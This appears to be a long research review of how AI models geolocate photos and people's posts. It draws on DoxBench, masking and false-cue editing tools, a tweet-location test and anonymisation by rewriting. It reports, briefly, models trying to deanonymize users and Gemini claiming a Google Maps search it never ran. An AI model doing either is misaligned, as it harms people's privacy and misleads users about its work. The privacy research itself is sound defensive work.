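o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth for the river photo. Its stated reason was that upstream dams had recently trapped silt and turned the lower river from brown to blue-green. When Alexander added that the photo was from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first, although it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one. It apparently needed only the date to apply the facts about the dams correctly. Those facts are broad world knowledge, useful to any hydrologist. But Alexander repeated the test only once, so o3 might have changed its answer by chance.

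Alexander's readers had mixed results, some of which he published in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tried ten photos on o3. It identified a resort in Costa Rica exactly and a place in Jerusalem to within 1 km, but it placed central Illinois in Japan and Buffalo, New York, in Wales. For another reader's photo of mountains in Kyrgyzstan, it guessed Colorado. The first reader concluded that o3 did best at tourist destinations, and Alexander found this the most useful rule for predicting when it would succeed. The Nepalese trail is popular with tourists, but his old street in Michigan is not.

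This pattern suggests that o3's success depended heavily on how often a place, or places like it, appeared in its training data. It is also a reason for caution about the Flickr results. If much-photographed places are common in that collection, the models could be considerably worse at locating a selfie on an ordinary residential street. Anthropic's overall figures don't separate much-photographed places from ordinary ones.

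Some of o3's success may also have come from information outside the photo. *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes a test by the programmer Simon Willison, who gave o3 a photo taken from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. The model spent almost seven minutes cropping and enlarging parts of it. It cited a Californian number plate, poppies, beach cottages and the hills behind the town, then guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, with El Granada's area as its second choice. Willison later discovered that o3 had access to his approximate location. He repeated the test with photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires and still found its answers convincing, but the El Granada result is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic's test avoids this problem because its 6,000 photos came from all over the world.

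It is also unclear how much reasoning contributed. Piper used a very long prompt that told o3 to list what it saw before interpreting it, keep five candidate regions, and look for evidence against the leading one. She said this improved its guesses considerably, which would suggest that the procedure mattered as well as the model's knowledge. But Alexander pointed out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason at length before answering, did almost as well as reasoning models on a public benchmark called DeepGuessr.

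Alexander raised this in reply to Daniel Kang, a reader who suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on tasks resembling GeoGuessr. If Kang was right, part of o3's ability might have been a specialised skill not needed for other work. Alexander thought GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had probably received less training of this kind, so their scores count against the idea that it explains most of the ability.

### What expert players look for

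Expert players can at least write down the cues they use. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations covering 500 Street View scenes. The explanations came from two players in GeoGuessr's Champion Division and from Radu Casapu, who won the game's 2025 World Cup. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. A language model then assigned each point in the explanations to up to three categories.

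| Type of cue | Times cited |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as poles and bollards | 941 |
| Vegetation | 797 |
| Architecture | 404 |
| Terrain | 388 |
| Climate | 383 |
| Game-specific information | 308 |
| Language | 218 |
| Vehicles | 212 |
| Geology | 189 |
| Culture | 84 |

Vegetation, terrain, climate and geology together account for about 45% of these citations, and infrastructure for 24%. Much of the experts' evidence therefore depends on broad knowledge of the natural environment. But the counts don't measure how much each cue contributed. For example, an expert might identify a country from a single bollard, then make three remarks about plants that only confirm it.

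One player's explanation shows how the experts combine these cues. The photo shows a raised asphalt road between flooded fields of rice and corn, which the player says is a landscape found mainly in Southeast Asia. A motorcycle has a short white number plate of a kind used in Bangladesh and Thailand. In Thailand, such a road would probably be concrete, so Bangladesh is more likely. Within Bangladesh, corn grows mainly in three western divisions, and the small trees along the road look like fruit trees, which are most common in one of those divisions, Rajshahi. The player was certain about Bangladesh and thought Rajshahi was the most likely division.

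The player needed narrow knowledge of number plates, broad knowledge of crops, and the ability to eliminate one country after another. A model that didn't know about the plates could still infer a good deal from the road surface and the crops, but it might be less able to rule out other countries in the region.

Different experts also cite different evidence for the same scene. When Talreja and colleagues compared the experts' explanations, agreement averaged only 57 out of 100. The players had not tried to list everything they saw, so some of the difference comes from what they chose to mention. Still, the low agreement suggests that many scenes contain more than enough evidence to identify the country, and that deleting the facts behind one expert's explanation would often leave another's intact.

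Models may also rely on more than one type of cue. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) grouped its test images by the visual elements they contained. OpenAI's o1 was the best model at naming the country, with an accuracy of about 85%. For most types of element, each model's accuracy was close to its overall average. If models had depended on one type of cue, they should have done much better on images that contained it. However, an image grouped under one element usually contains others too, so this is weaker evidence than hiding the cues one by one.

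### Knowledge that helps only in the game

The game-specific cues in the table concern how Google made the Street View images. Google has used several generations of camera, and Geotips' *Tips and tricks for GeoGuessr game* advises players to check the image quality as soon as a round begins. Sam Patterson, a competitive player whose comments Willison collected, explains that the second generation has low resolution, the third leaves a distinctive blur around the car, and the fourth is the sharpest. Most countries have images from only one or two generations, and Patterson says India can be recognised from the camera generation alone.

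The survey car can also reveal the country. In Nigeria and Tunisia, another vehicle follows it. In South Africa's Kruger National Park, the car has a camouflage pattern that, according to Geotips, appears nowhere else. Software faults are also useful to players. Patterson mentions that images from Senegal, Montenegro and Albania have large breaks in the sky where the software joined the pictures badly.

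Players also learn which countries lack official Street View coverage. GeoHints, another players' guide, marks these countries and advises against guessing them. The season of the images can also help. The player who identified Bangladesh noticed the flooded fields and green plants, inferred that Google had photographed the area during the summer monsoon, and remembered that Rajshahi was one of two divisions with images from that time of year.

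Knowledge of Google's survey cars, cameras and coverage is the clearest example of narrow knowledge in photo location, because hardly anyone needs it except to play the game. It is useless for ordinary photos. A tourist's photo shows no survey car, was taken with the tourist's own camera, and may come from a country where Google has never collected images. A player who applied the rule about coverage to Flickr photos would rule out some true locations. The models' success on Anthropic's 6,000 photos therefore cannot depend on this knowledge.

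Deleting a model's knowledge of Street View's cameras and cars would remove almost nothing useful, but it would barely improve people's privacy. It could also mislead a developer who tested the result on Street View images. The model's accuracy might fall on those images because it no longer recognised the cameras and cars, while it could locate a private holiday photo as well as before.

Much of what players memorise applies outside the game. Patterson made hundreds of flashcards to memorise road lines, power poles, bollards, architecture and number plates, all of which can appear in anyone's photos. These facts probably help less with Flickr photos than with Street View, though, since many Flickr photos don't show a road.

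### Accurate guesses with poor explanations

The models that Talreja and colleagues tested were often almost as good as the experts at identifying the country, but much worse at explaining their answers. A language model scored each explanation out of 100 by how closely its evidence matched an expert's. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model only the location, without the photo, and had it invent explanations.

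| | Correct country | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts | 90–97% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58% | 24 |
| Explanations invented without the photo | – | 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the country more often than one of the experts. GPT-4.1 was wrong far more often but had a slightly higher explanation score. Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, identified the country in more than half the scenes, but its explanations were only a little closer to the experts' than the invented ones were.

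The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have, and a model loses points for sound evidence that the expert didn't mention. The automatic scores for individual explanations also differed from human graders' scores by about 12 points on average, although averages over hundreds of explanations should be more reliable.

Some faults are obvious from the models' explanations alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and wrote that blurred letters on a bus stop suggested the nearby town of Zolotonosha. It then claimed that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact location, though it had no access to Google Maps. Other models offered evidence that was true but useless, such as a blue sky with white clouds.

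The experts' explanations are a good guide to what evidence a scene contains, but a model may have reached the same answer from different evidence.

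## Hiding clues in photographs to see what changes

Researchers can find out which evidence a model used by altering a photo and asking the model about it again. They have covered or blurred cues, removed text and planted false signs. Several of these experiments use photos from DoxBench, a collection that Luo and colleagues built to study how models reveal where people live and spend their time.

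### The DoxBench photos

DoxBench contains 500 photos that the researchers took with iPhones in six parts of California, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. Some show a recognisable person in a public place, some show a home with nobody there, and some show a recognisable person at a home. In 46 photos, the surroundings appear mainly as reflections, for example in a car's bodywork. The photos were new, so the models could not have memorised them, although their training data might have included other pictures of the same streets.

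The researchers asked each model "Where is it?" and told it to reply with an address. They gave the same task to 268 people who had little or no experience locating photos and could search the web.

| | Gave a checkable address | Median error | Within 1,850 feet | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 13.1 bits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 17.0 bits |
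| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 16.5 bits |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 16.3 bits |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 16.3 bits |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 30.9 km | 7.5% | 12.2 bits |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 30.0 km | 5.3% | 4.0 bits |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 3.9 bits |

The median error covers only the photos a model answered and excludes outlying guesses. GPT-4o looks extremely accurate on this measure, probably because it gave an address only when the photo made the answer obvious. The share of photos located within 1,850 feet, California's threshold for precise location, counts every photo. GPT-4o did no better than the non-experts on that measure.

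The last column combines how often a model answers with how close it gets. One bit of information halves the area that someone would have to search. Luo and colleagues calculate it as follows:

information = H + r × log₂(A ÷ (π × median error × mean error))

Here r is the share of photos for which the model gives an address, and A is the Earth's land area, 148 million km². H lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when a model answers half the time. H allows for the possibility that the model's choice to answer reveals something about the location.

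For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median error was 4.63 km and the mean 14.75 km, which gives an area of about 215 km². The Earth's land is about 690,000 times larger, and that is worth 19.4 bits. Because Gemini answered only 84.5% of the time, the 19.4 bits shrink to 16.4. H adds 0.6, for a total of 17.0. (Luo and colleagues multiply all their figures by 100, so they print this one as 1,701.61.)

The measure has two weaknesses. H gives a model up to one bit for answering erratically, even if its answers are useless. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can find the street, because California covers about 424,000 km² and just recognising the state is worth more than 8 bits, or about half of Gemini's score.

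Web search makes a model much better at finding the street where a photograph was taken. On 50 Street View images from across the United States, o3 placed 16% within 1,850 feet of the correct location without tools and 34% with a search tool. Deleting a narrow fact from a model's weights will protect people less if the model can look that fact up.

### Asking models to list the cues first

Luo and colleagues also sorted the cues in models' explanations into categories. They used 596 explanations from o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all for photos of homes whose metropolitan area the model had identified correctly. They used another model, o4-mini, to process the explanations and add, merge or revise categories along the way. The list stopped changing after 552 explanations, when it had 102 categories.

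The ten most common cue categories include architectural styles, vegetation, lighting and road layout, which mostly require broad world knowledge. They also include number-plate patterns, street signs, house numbers and the design of public rubbish bins. The top category, "Regional Visual Styles", is vague enough to cover almost anything. The counts cover only successful guesses, so the same cues might be just as common in wrong ones.

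In a separate test, the researchers told four models to analyse the cues before giving an address. On photos for which the models had already given an answer, the share of guesses within 1,850 feet rose by 4.9 percentage points on average. The models improved mostly by avoiding very large mistakes. GPT-4.1's mean error fell from 41.6 km to 17.8 km, but its median fell only from 7.3 km to 6.5 km. Claude Opus 4's mean error fell from 343 km to 28 km.

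The prompt gave the models no new facts, so they must have made better use of the photo or of what they already knew. That fits the general-reasoning hypothesis. But Gekhman and colleagues found that writing more also helps models recall facts, and this experiment can't separate better reasoning from better recall.

Luo and colleagues report even larger gains on photos that the models had previously declined to locate, but accuracy on those photos started at zero by definition. When GPT-4o had to discuss the cues first, it gave an address for 74% of these photos and placed 11.6% within 1,850 feet of the true location, so it had often been able to answer when it declined.

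The researchers then split the work between two models: one listed the cues, and the other used the list to work out the address. With GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, this raised the share of guesses within 1,850 feet by another 6.4 percentage points on average, again on photos the models had already answered. These models seem to be limited by how well they notice cues, as well as by how well they know what the cues mean.

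### Covering and blurring cues

Luo and colleagues describe two masking experiments with o3 in detail, both on photos from outside the California set. One photo showed a church beside Dushu Lake in Suzhou, China, with a stainless-steel cross, and o3 named the church. When the researchers covered the cross, o3 could name only the city, based on the broad stretch of water and the skyline.

The other photo came from Cleveland, Ohio. The researchers covered the main cue, and o3 still found the right address from the waterfront and the railway tracks. They report that accuracy fell in several similar experiments, but they give no overall figure and don't report covering an unimportant part of the same photos as a control. The two cases show that o3 can depend on a single cue in one photo and do without the main cue in another, but they don't show which is more common.

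In a slightly larger test, the researchers manually blurred the parts of the photos that seemed to reveal the location, then compared three models' results before and after.

| | Within 1,850 feet, before and after | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% → 7% | 0.2 km → 5.7 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% → 25% | 1.0 km → 1.6 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% → 0% | 1.3 km → 3.7 km |

Blurring made exact answers much rarer, but the typical guess was still within 6 km. Luo and colleagues conclude that blurring removes the most obvious cues but leaves other ways to find the answer. Judging by the percentages, the test covered only about 20 photos, so the differences between the models may be due to chance.

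Random noise, which covers the whole picture in speckles, had less predictable effects. In one photo, moderate noise made o3 misread street signs for "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", which led it to the wrong place. With more noise, o3 partly recovered because it stopped relying on the signs and used other cues. In a second photo, where identifying the location depended on the markings of rubbish bins, moderate noise made o3 fail completely. In a third, of a distinctive rock formation, o3 found the place even at the highest noise level.

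The street signs show that accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as a cue gets harder to see, because a cue the model misreads can lower accuracy more than one it can't read at all.

### Removing the text

Signs, shop names and number plates are the obvious cues to test on a larger scale. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy with and without visible text on two sets of images. The first has 6,152 street-level images from 396 cities around the world, which volunteers uploaded to the mapping services Mapillary and KartaView. The second has 2,929 photos of American restaurants, hotels, parks and other places that users added to Google Maps.

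| | Correct city, with and without text | Median error, with and without text |
|---|---|---|
| **Streets worldwide** | | |
| o3 | 46.6% → 24.0% | 3.7 km → 186.9 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% → 21.0% | 2.6 km → 110.6 km |
| **Places in the US** | | |
| o3 | 26.1% → 18.9% | 192.3 km → 248.7 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% → 21.4% | 146.3 km → 167.1 km |

Without text, city accuracy fell by 23 to 28 percentage points on the street images but only about 7 on the American photos. Accuracy on the American photos was lower to begin with, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the models lost about half their correct answers on the street images and about a quarter on the American ones.

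Li and colleagues attribute the rest to the content of the text. In street photos from around the world, the language of a sign can identify the country, and a place name can identify the city. The photos in the American set all come from the United States, so English text rules out almost nothing. Many of them show interiors or chain businesses, and the name of a chain with hundreds of branches does little to identify the particular branch.

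Text in a photo therefore matters most when it distinguishes between the possible answers. If it doesn't, reading every word correctly may not help the model.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Li and colleagues call the experiment text masking, but they also describe it as a comparison of images with and without text. If the images without text are different photos rather than the same photos with the text covered, part of the gap may reflect other differences, since a photo with no signs is more likely to show a quiet or rural place. Li and colleagues also report no control in which they covered areas without text.

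Even without text, the models could roughly locate some photos. Half of Gemini's guesses on the street images were still within 111 km. In a photo with no readable words, showing a wooded footpath in Echternach, Luxembourg, o3 identified ivy, a steep roof, a pastel house and a narrow valley. It guessed Cochem in Germany, which is in the wrong country but only about 70 km away.

### Deleting a cue and planting a false one

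In 2026 several groups published tools that edit photos before people share them, to stop models from working out where the photos were taken. The tests of these tools are larger than most masking experiments, but many of the edits add false clues as well as hiding real ones.

Two unrelated tools share the name GeoCloak. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked o3 to choose one location cue in each of 172 DoxBench photos. An image editor then made three versions of each photo: one with the cue removed and the background filled in, one with the cue replaced by something misleading or less informative, and one with a false cue added. In separate tests, the researchers covered the same area with a white patch or blurred it. The table shows how often o3 then located the photos correctly.

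| Change to the photo | Country | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| Cover the cue | 95.5% | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| Blur the cue | 93.2% | 24.0% | 10.1% |
| Remove the cue | 95.6% | 22.1% | 11.9% |
| Replace the cue | 75.9% | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| Add a false cue | 71.4% | 13.2% | 4.9% |

Hiding one cue had little effect on guesses of the country and a modest effect on guesses of the city. Adding a false cue harmed the guesses far more, even though most of the true evidence stayed in the picture. In one example, o3 recognised a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, partly from its Tiffany & Co. and Gucci shops. It still recognised the street after the editor removed the Tiffany shopfront. When the editor added a plaque that appeared to honour the Cuban writer José Martí, o3 changed its guess to Coral Gables, Florida.

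Removing cues may have had a small effect partly because of which cues the researchers chose. They ranked cues by how little of the picture each one occupied, weighted at 80%, and how much it seemed to reveal, weighted at 20%, so a moderately useful sign covering 2% of a photo would outrank a decisive shopfront covering 30%. Always removing the most informative cue might have reduced accuracy more.

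The large drop in accuracy from adding a false cue shows that the model gave the planted plaque more weight than the remaining evidence, whereas a drop from removing a cue shows that the model needed that cue. A well-informed person might also be misled by the plaque. The model has to know something about the false cue to be misled by it, and a model that had never connected José Martí with Florida would probably still have guessed Ohio.

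The complete tool tries all three edits and keeps the one that moves o3's guess the furthest. With these edits, o3's city accuracy fell from 28.6% to 9.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't used to choose the edits, and its accuracy fell from 44.6% to 11.8%. These figures are good evidence that the tool protects photos, but weak evidence of how much any true cue mattered, because they combine the effects of removing true evidence and adding false evidence.

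The other *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines even more kinds of changes. It can replace text, swap or erase objects, add decoys and change the style of background buildings. It can also add adversarial noise, a faint pattern designed to disrupt how models process an image. The system stops editing when Gemini 2.5 Pro can no longer name the country, or after 20 rounds. Across 11 combinations of model and method, average city accuracy fell from 41.2% to 9.9%. For the strongest combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt, it fell from 51.3% to 13.8%.

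Wu and colleagues also tested GeoShield, an earlier tool that adds adversarial noise mostly to the parts of a photo that reveal its location. It reduced average city accuracy to 19.7%, but people rated its image quality at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the edited photos.

Adversarial noise is a poor test of which cues matter because it can also obscure much else in a photo. When Luo and colleagues added it to five photos, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could no longer answer simple questions about them, such as what was written on a road sign or how many flower pots stood above a garage.

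A third editing tool, GeoShift, is designed to make the model guess a particular wrong location. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) first choose a distant location with similar climate, terrain and buildings, then change a few small cues in the photo to match it. Their 525 test photos exclude famous landmarks and direct indications of location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km of their true location before editing and 3.8% afterwards. GPT-5-mini's share fell from 17.0% to 2.5%. The median error rose from tens of kilometres to more than 1,000 km, a much larger increase than one would expect if the edits had only removed a few cues.

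### Finding the country and finding the street

GeoShift leaves the broad features of a scene unchanged because, in Shi and colleagues' analysis, they mainly help a model find the general region. To find the exact place, the model relies much more on small, distinctive details.

The deletion experiments fit this account. When Xu and colleagues removed one cue, o3 failed on about 2% of the countries it had previously identified correctly, but on 23% of the cities. Blurring halved the share of photos that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed within 1,850 feet of the true location, yet its median error rose by only about 600 metres. In the Suzhou example, o3 could no longer identify the church but still named the city.

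Landmarks seem to follow the same pattern. Wu and colleagues separated the unedited photos that prominently showed a world-famous landmark from the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73.0% of the landmark photos and 48.3% of the others, a gap of 25 points. For countries, the gap was only 6 points (93.9% and 87.9%). However, this compares different photos rather than the same photos with the landmark visible and hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped decide which landmarks counted as world-famous, so the landmark group may favour places the model already recognised.

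Latitude and longitude may even depend on different cues. Li and colleagues found that models estimated latitude better than longitude on the American photos. When uncertain, the models tended to choose a longitude near the middle of the country. Li and colleagues suggest that plants, climate and the angle of the sun partly indicate how far north a place is, while few natural features show how far east it is.

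Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. An exact address requires more information than a country, so hiding any cue is more likely to spoil the address, even if the model uses the same cues for both. Suppose a number plate, a building style and a street sign all point to Norway, but only the sign and the building style together point to Bergen. If the sign were hidden, the model could still identify the country but not the city, even though the sign had supported both answers. To show that the two depend on different cues, researchers would need to find cues whose removal harms identification of the country more than the choice of city within the right country, which none of these experiments measures.

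The difference matters for privacy either way, because someone who covers the street sign in a selfie may hide the street but still reveal the city.

### Small cues and narrow knowledge

Interpreting a small detail in a photo can require broad knowledge, so Shi and colleagues' finding that inferring a precise location depends on small details doesn't necessarily support the narrow-knowledge hypothesis. Wu and colleagues show a photo from Cambodia in which the most revealing cue is a small sign on the floor, written in Khmer. A model needs to recognise Khmer script to use this cue, and knowledge of languages has many other uses.

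A large clue can also depend on narrow knowledge. A skyline can fill half a photo, but knowing what Suzhou's looks like helps with little except recognising Suzhou. Masking would show that the skyline matters, just as it would show that the Khmer sign matters. It wouldn't show whether a developer could delete the knowledge behind either clue without losing much else.

Interpreting most cues requires several kinds of knowledge. Given a photo of a street in Jakarta, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated an Indonesian sign warning drivers about a bus crossing, identified the bus system named on it as one that exists only in Jakarta, and recognized the B at the start of a number plate as the city's code. Few people need to know the plate code, but reading Indonesian is a widely useful skill.

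The text experiment suggests that models identify cities in street photos largely by reading. Deleting a few facts would therefore probably not stop them, and removing the ability to read would eliminate one of the most useful things a vision-language model does. For example, a model that couldn't read signs would be of little help to a blind person in an unfamiliar street.

Hiding the text in the photo leaves the model's abilities intact but puts the burden on the person sharing the photo. Wu and colleagues' system needs the true location, takes a median of 8.3 minutes and costs about $0.32 per photo, and it can't protect photos that are already online.

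## Locating people from their posts: many weak clues combined

Posts can reveal where someone lives even when no single post does. For example, one post might mention a baseball team, another might complain about a late train, and a third might use a word common in only one part of the country. Far fewer people fit all three clues than fit any one of them. Aggregation means combining many weak clues into a confident conclusion. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how AI agents build profiles of people, lists aggregation among the root causes of the privacy risk.

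If a model locates people by combining many clues, deleting one fact from the model should make little difference, because the other clues remain. The effect depends on how much each clue contributes.

### The arithmetic of aggregation

Bits can measure the strength of a cue as well as the precision of a location guess. A cue that half the candidates match is worth 1 bit, and one that a quarter of them match is worth 2:

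bits = log₂(1 ÷ share of candidates who match the cue)

Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, since halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Suppose two writers each reveal 20 bits, one through ten independent cues of 2 bits each and the other through one cue of 15 bits and five of 1 bit. A full date of birth provides almost 15 bits if the candidates' ages are spread evenly over 80 years. The table shows how many candidates remain when each writer hides their strongest cues.

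| Cues hidden | Ten 2-bit cues | One 15-bit cue and five 1-bit cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The strongest one | 4 | 31,000 |
| The strongest three | 61 | 125,000 |

Hiding one cue hardly protects the first writer. They would have to hide eight of the ten to be as safe as the second writer is after hiding one.

A model gets no bits from a cue it doesn't understand, so deleting a fact from the model is like hiding the corresponding cue in every text at once. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) gives the example of a commenter who walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. A model that had never learned about the shark would have almost no evidence of where the commenter was.

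These sums assume that the cues are independent, which cues about a place rarely are. The correction is to count only what the second cue adds to the first:

bits from A and B = bits from A + bits from B among people who match A

Correlated cues narrow the candidates less than independent ones, but hiding one of them also has less effect. Suppose a quarter of the candidates support a Boston baseball team and a quarter use New England slang. If these cues were independent, they would together provide 4 bits. But if half of the team's supporters use the slang, an eighth of all candidates match both cues, so together they provide only 3 bits. If one of the first writer's ten cues provided 2 bits and each of the others added 1, the ten would total 11 bits and leave about 490 candidates. Hiding one cue would then double the number of candidates instead of quadrupling it.

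In the extreme case, two cues give the same information. Staab and colleagues imagine a commenter who mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. If only one of these statements is hidden, a reader can still easily work out the commenter's age from the other.

Two cues can also provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. For example, few people both use New England slang and support a Texan team. If each cue matched one candidate in four, it would provide 2 bits on its own. If only one candidate in 64 matched both, the pair would provide 6 bits instead of 4.

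### Finding homes from a week of tweets

In the same study as its photo test, Anthropic tested how well models locate people from text. It used GeoText, a public collection of location-tagged tweets from 2010. Each model read one week of a user's posts and had to say where the user lived. Anthropic defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they sent the most messages. The test covered 1,697 users, and the models had a search tool, which they did not have in the photo test.

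| Model | Median distance error | Users for whom it searched |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | over 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | over 99% |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 km | over 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.0 km | 87% |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | over 99% |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km | – |

GeoText has been public for years, so the models might have memorised it. To test this, Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users. No model could locate them. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York. A monitor also blocked any search that contained a pseudonym or a run of words copied from a post.

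The probe rules out one kind of recall, in which the model links a pseudonym to a place. But the collection's creators had replaced the original usernames, so a model that had seen the same tweets elsewhere in its training data would not have recognised the pseudonyms, though it might still have recognised the tweets.

At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic examined how:

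- 95 of them (70%) had mentioned things like a student residence, a named venue, a street or a postcode.
- 17 (13%) had given themselves away through dialect, slang, local radio and television, transit lines, local events or sports teams.
- 23 (17%) were mostly lucky guesses, in which a model worked out the metropolitan area and named the centre of a city where the user happened to live.

Strong cues therefore account for most of the very precise answers, and the correction for correlated cues helps explain why. Dialect, a television station and a baseball team may all indicate Boston, but once a model has identified Boston, another cue of this kind adds almost nothing. Shrinking a circle's radius from 20 km to 1 km reduces its area by a factor of 400, which takes nearly 9 more bits. The name of a student residence can supply all of those bits. Transit lines and local events can also distinguish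 one part of a city from another, but dialect and sports teams usually can't, so the answers for some of the 17 users may also have been lucky guesses.

The split doesn't cover the other 92% of users. The best model placed half of all users within about 20 km, which is often close enough to identify the metropolitan area. Weak cues may have contributed much more to the answers for that 92%, but Anthropic did not sort those answers by type of cue, so we can't conclude that 70% of all successful location guesses depend on a named place.

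### The effect of search and of old data

The best and worst median errors differ by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about ten in the photo test. Anthropic infers that the abilities needed to locate people from text are now common across models. The search tool may instead have supplied facts that the weaker models lacked. Anthropic reports no results without search, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Searching more often didn't guarantee a better result, since Kimi K3 used search for far fewer users than Sonnet 5 did but had a smaller median error.

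A model with a search tool can look up a student residence it doesn't know, as long as it recognises that the name is worth searching. But search can also mislead. One user had written a memorial post for a grandmother that included her surname. Both Mythos models searched for the surname or for genealogical records and found the family's metropolitan area, but they missed the user's home by 87 to 95 km. Anthropic saw models regularly try to deanonymize users to locate them. It suspects that its privacy restrictions limited the scores, and that unrestricted search and several rounds of research would produce more accurate answers and perhaps larger differences between models. Refusals may also have affected the comparison, because in the accompanying chart, Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation*, a user whom a model declined to place counts as a miss at every distance.

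The data could have made people either harder or easier to locate. Some of the venues and bus routes that people mentioned in 2010 no longer exist, which makes them harder to find with a search engine today. One week of posts is also much less than many people have online now. But everyone in the collection had chosen to attach a location to their tweets, and such people may have named places more freely than someone trying to stay anonymous.

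### Looking things up and reasoning

*Beyond Memorization* introduced the argument that models infer personal facts rather than merely recall them. Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand with eight attributes, including location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time overall and 86.2% for location. A separate check for memorised comments found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

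The labels were the researchers' own judgements, since they couldn't ask the users. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from.

The researchers rated how hard each label was to work out, from 1 to 5. Labels at level 4 often required them to look something up, such as a local drink, but took less reasoning than those at level 3. GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3. The researchers then used a commercial tool from Microsoft to blank out names, places, dates, numbers and similar details, and tested GPT-4 again. The table shows three of the five levels.

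| Difficulty for people | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on redacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: usually stated directly | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| Level 3: more reasoning | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Level 4: more looking up | 84.2% | 52.6% |

Redaction hurt inference more than twice as much at level 4 as at level 3. An inference that depends on knowing about one local event fails when redaction removes the event's name, while an inference from the general content of the comments often still works. This is some of the clearest evidence that narrow knowledge and reasoning contribute to different inferences, although level 4 contained only 66 labels.

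Of those 66 labels, 37 were locations, so locating people seems to depend on specific facts more often than guessing their age or sex does. But GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right after the tool had removed every place name it could detect.

### Rewriting the text while another model guesses

Redaction tools look for fixed types of detail. Staab and colleagues tried a more flexible method in their 2024 study. In each round, one model reads the text and infers the author's attributes, then a second model receives these inferences and rewrites the passages that led to them. The next round starts from the new text, and neither model is given the earlier versions.

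In an example from *AgentStealth* (2025), which builds on this method, the guessing model inferred that an author was married from the words "travelling with my husband". The rewriting model replaced "husband" with "partner", but the guessing model could still infer a relationship. After another revision, it could no longer do so with confidence.

Staab and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles, then had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the final text. It was right 86.7% of the time on the original text. Its accuracy fell to 66.3% with the Microsoft tool, 45.3% with three rounds of rewriting, and 41.6% with five. Most of the reduction from rewriting came in the first three rounds.

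The results for location show what remained:

| Version of the text | Correct country | Correct state | Correct city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tool | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| One round of rewriting | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could almost never name the city, but it could still name the country for nearly half the labels. Similarly, hiding a cue in the photo experiments affected city guesses more than country guesses. A rewriting model can find the cues for a city because they are few and specific, but the cues for a country may be spread through the whole text, in its spelling, its vocabulary and the things its author takes for granted.

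Some of the remaining accuracy probably doesn't depend on cues, since a model that always guesses "United States" will often be right on a site with many American users. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 reported less direct evidence for its correct guesses on the rewritten text, and relied more on general assumptions. For example, when the rewriting had removed every mention of an author's sex but the topic was shades of lipstick, the model guessed "female".

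When GPT-4 rewrote the text without the guesses, five rounds protected authors less than two rounds with them. One would expect this if authors leave several overlapping clues, because a rewriter that removes the obvious one needs to be told that another still works.

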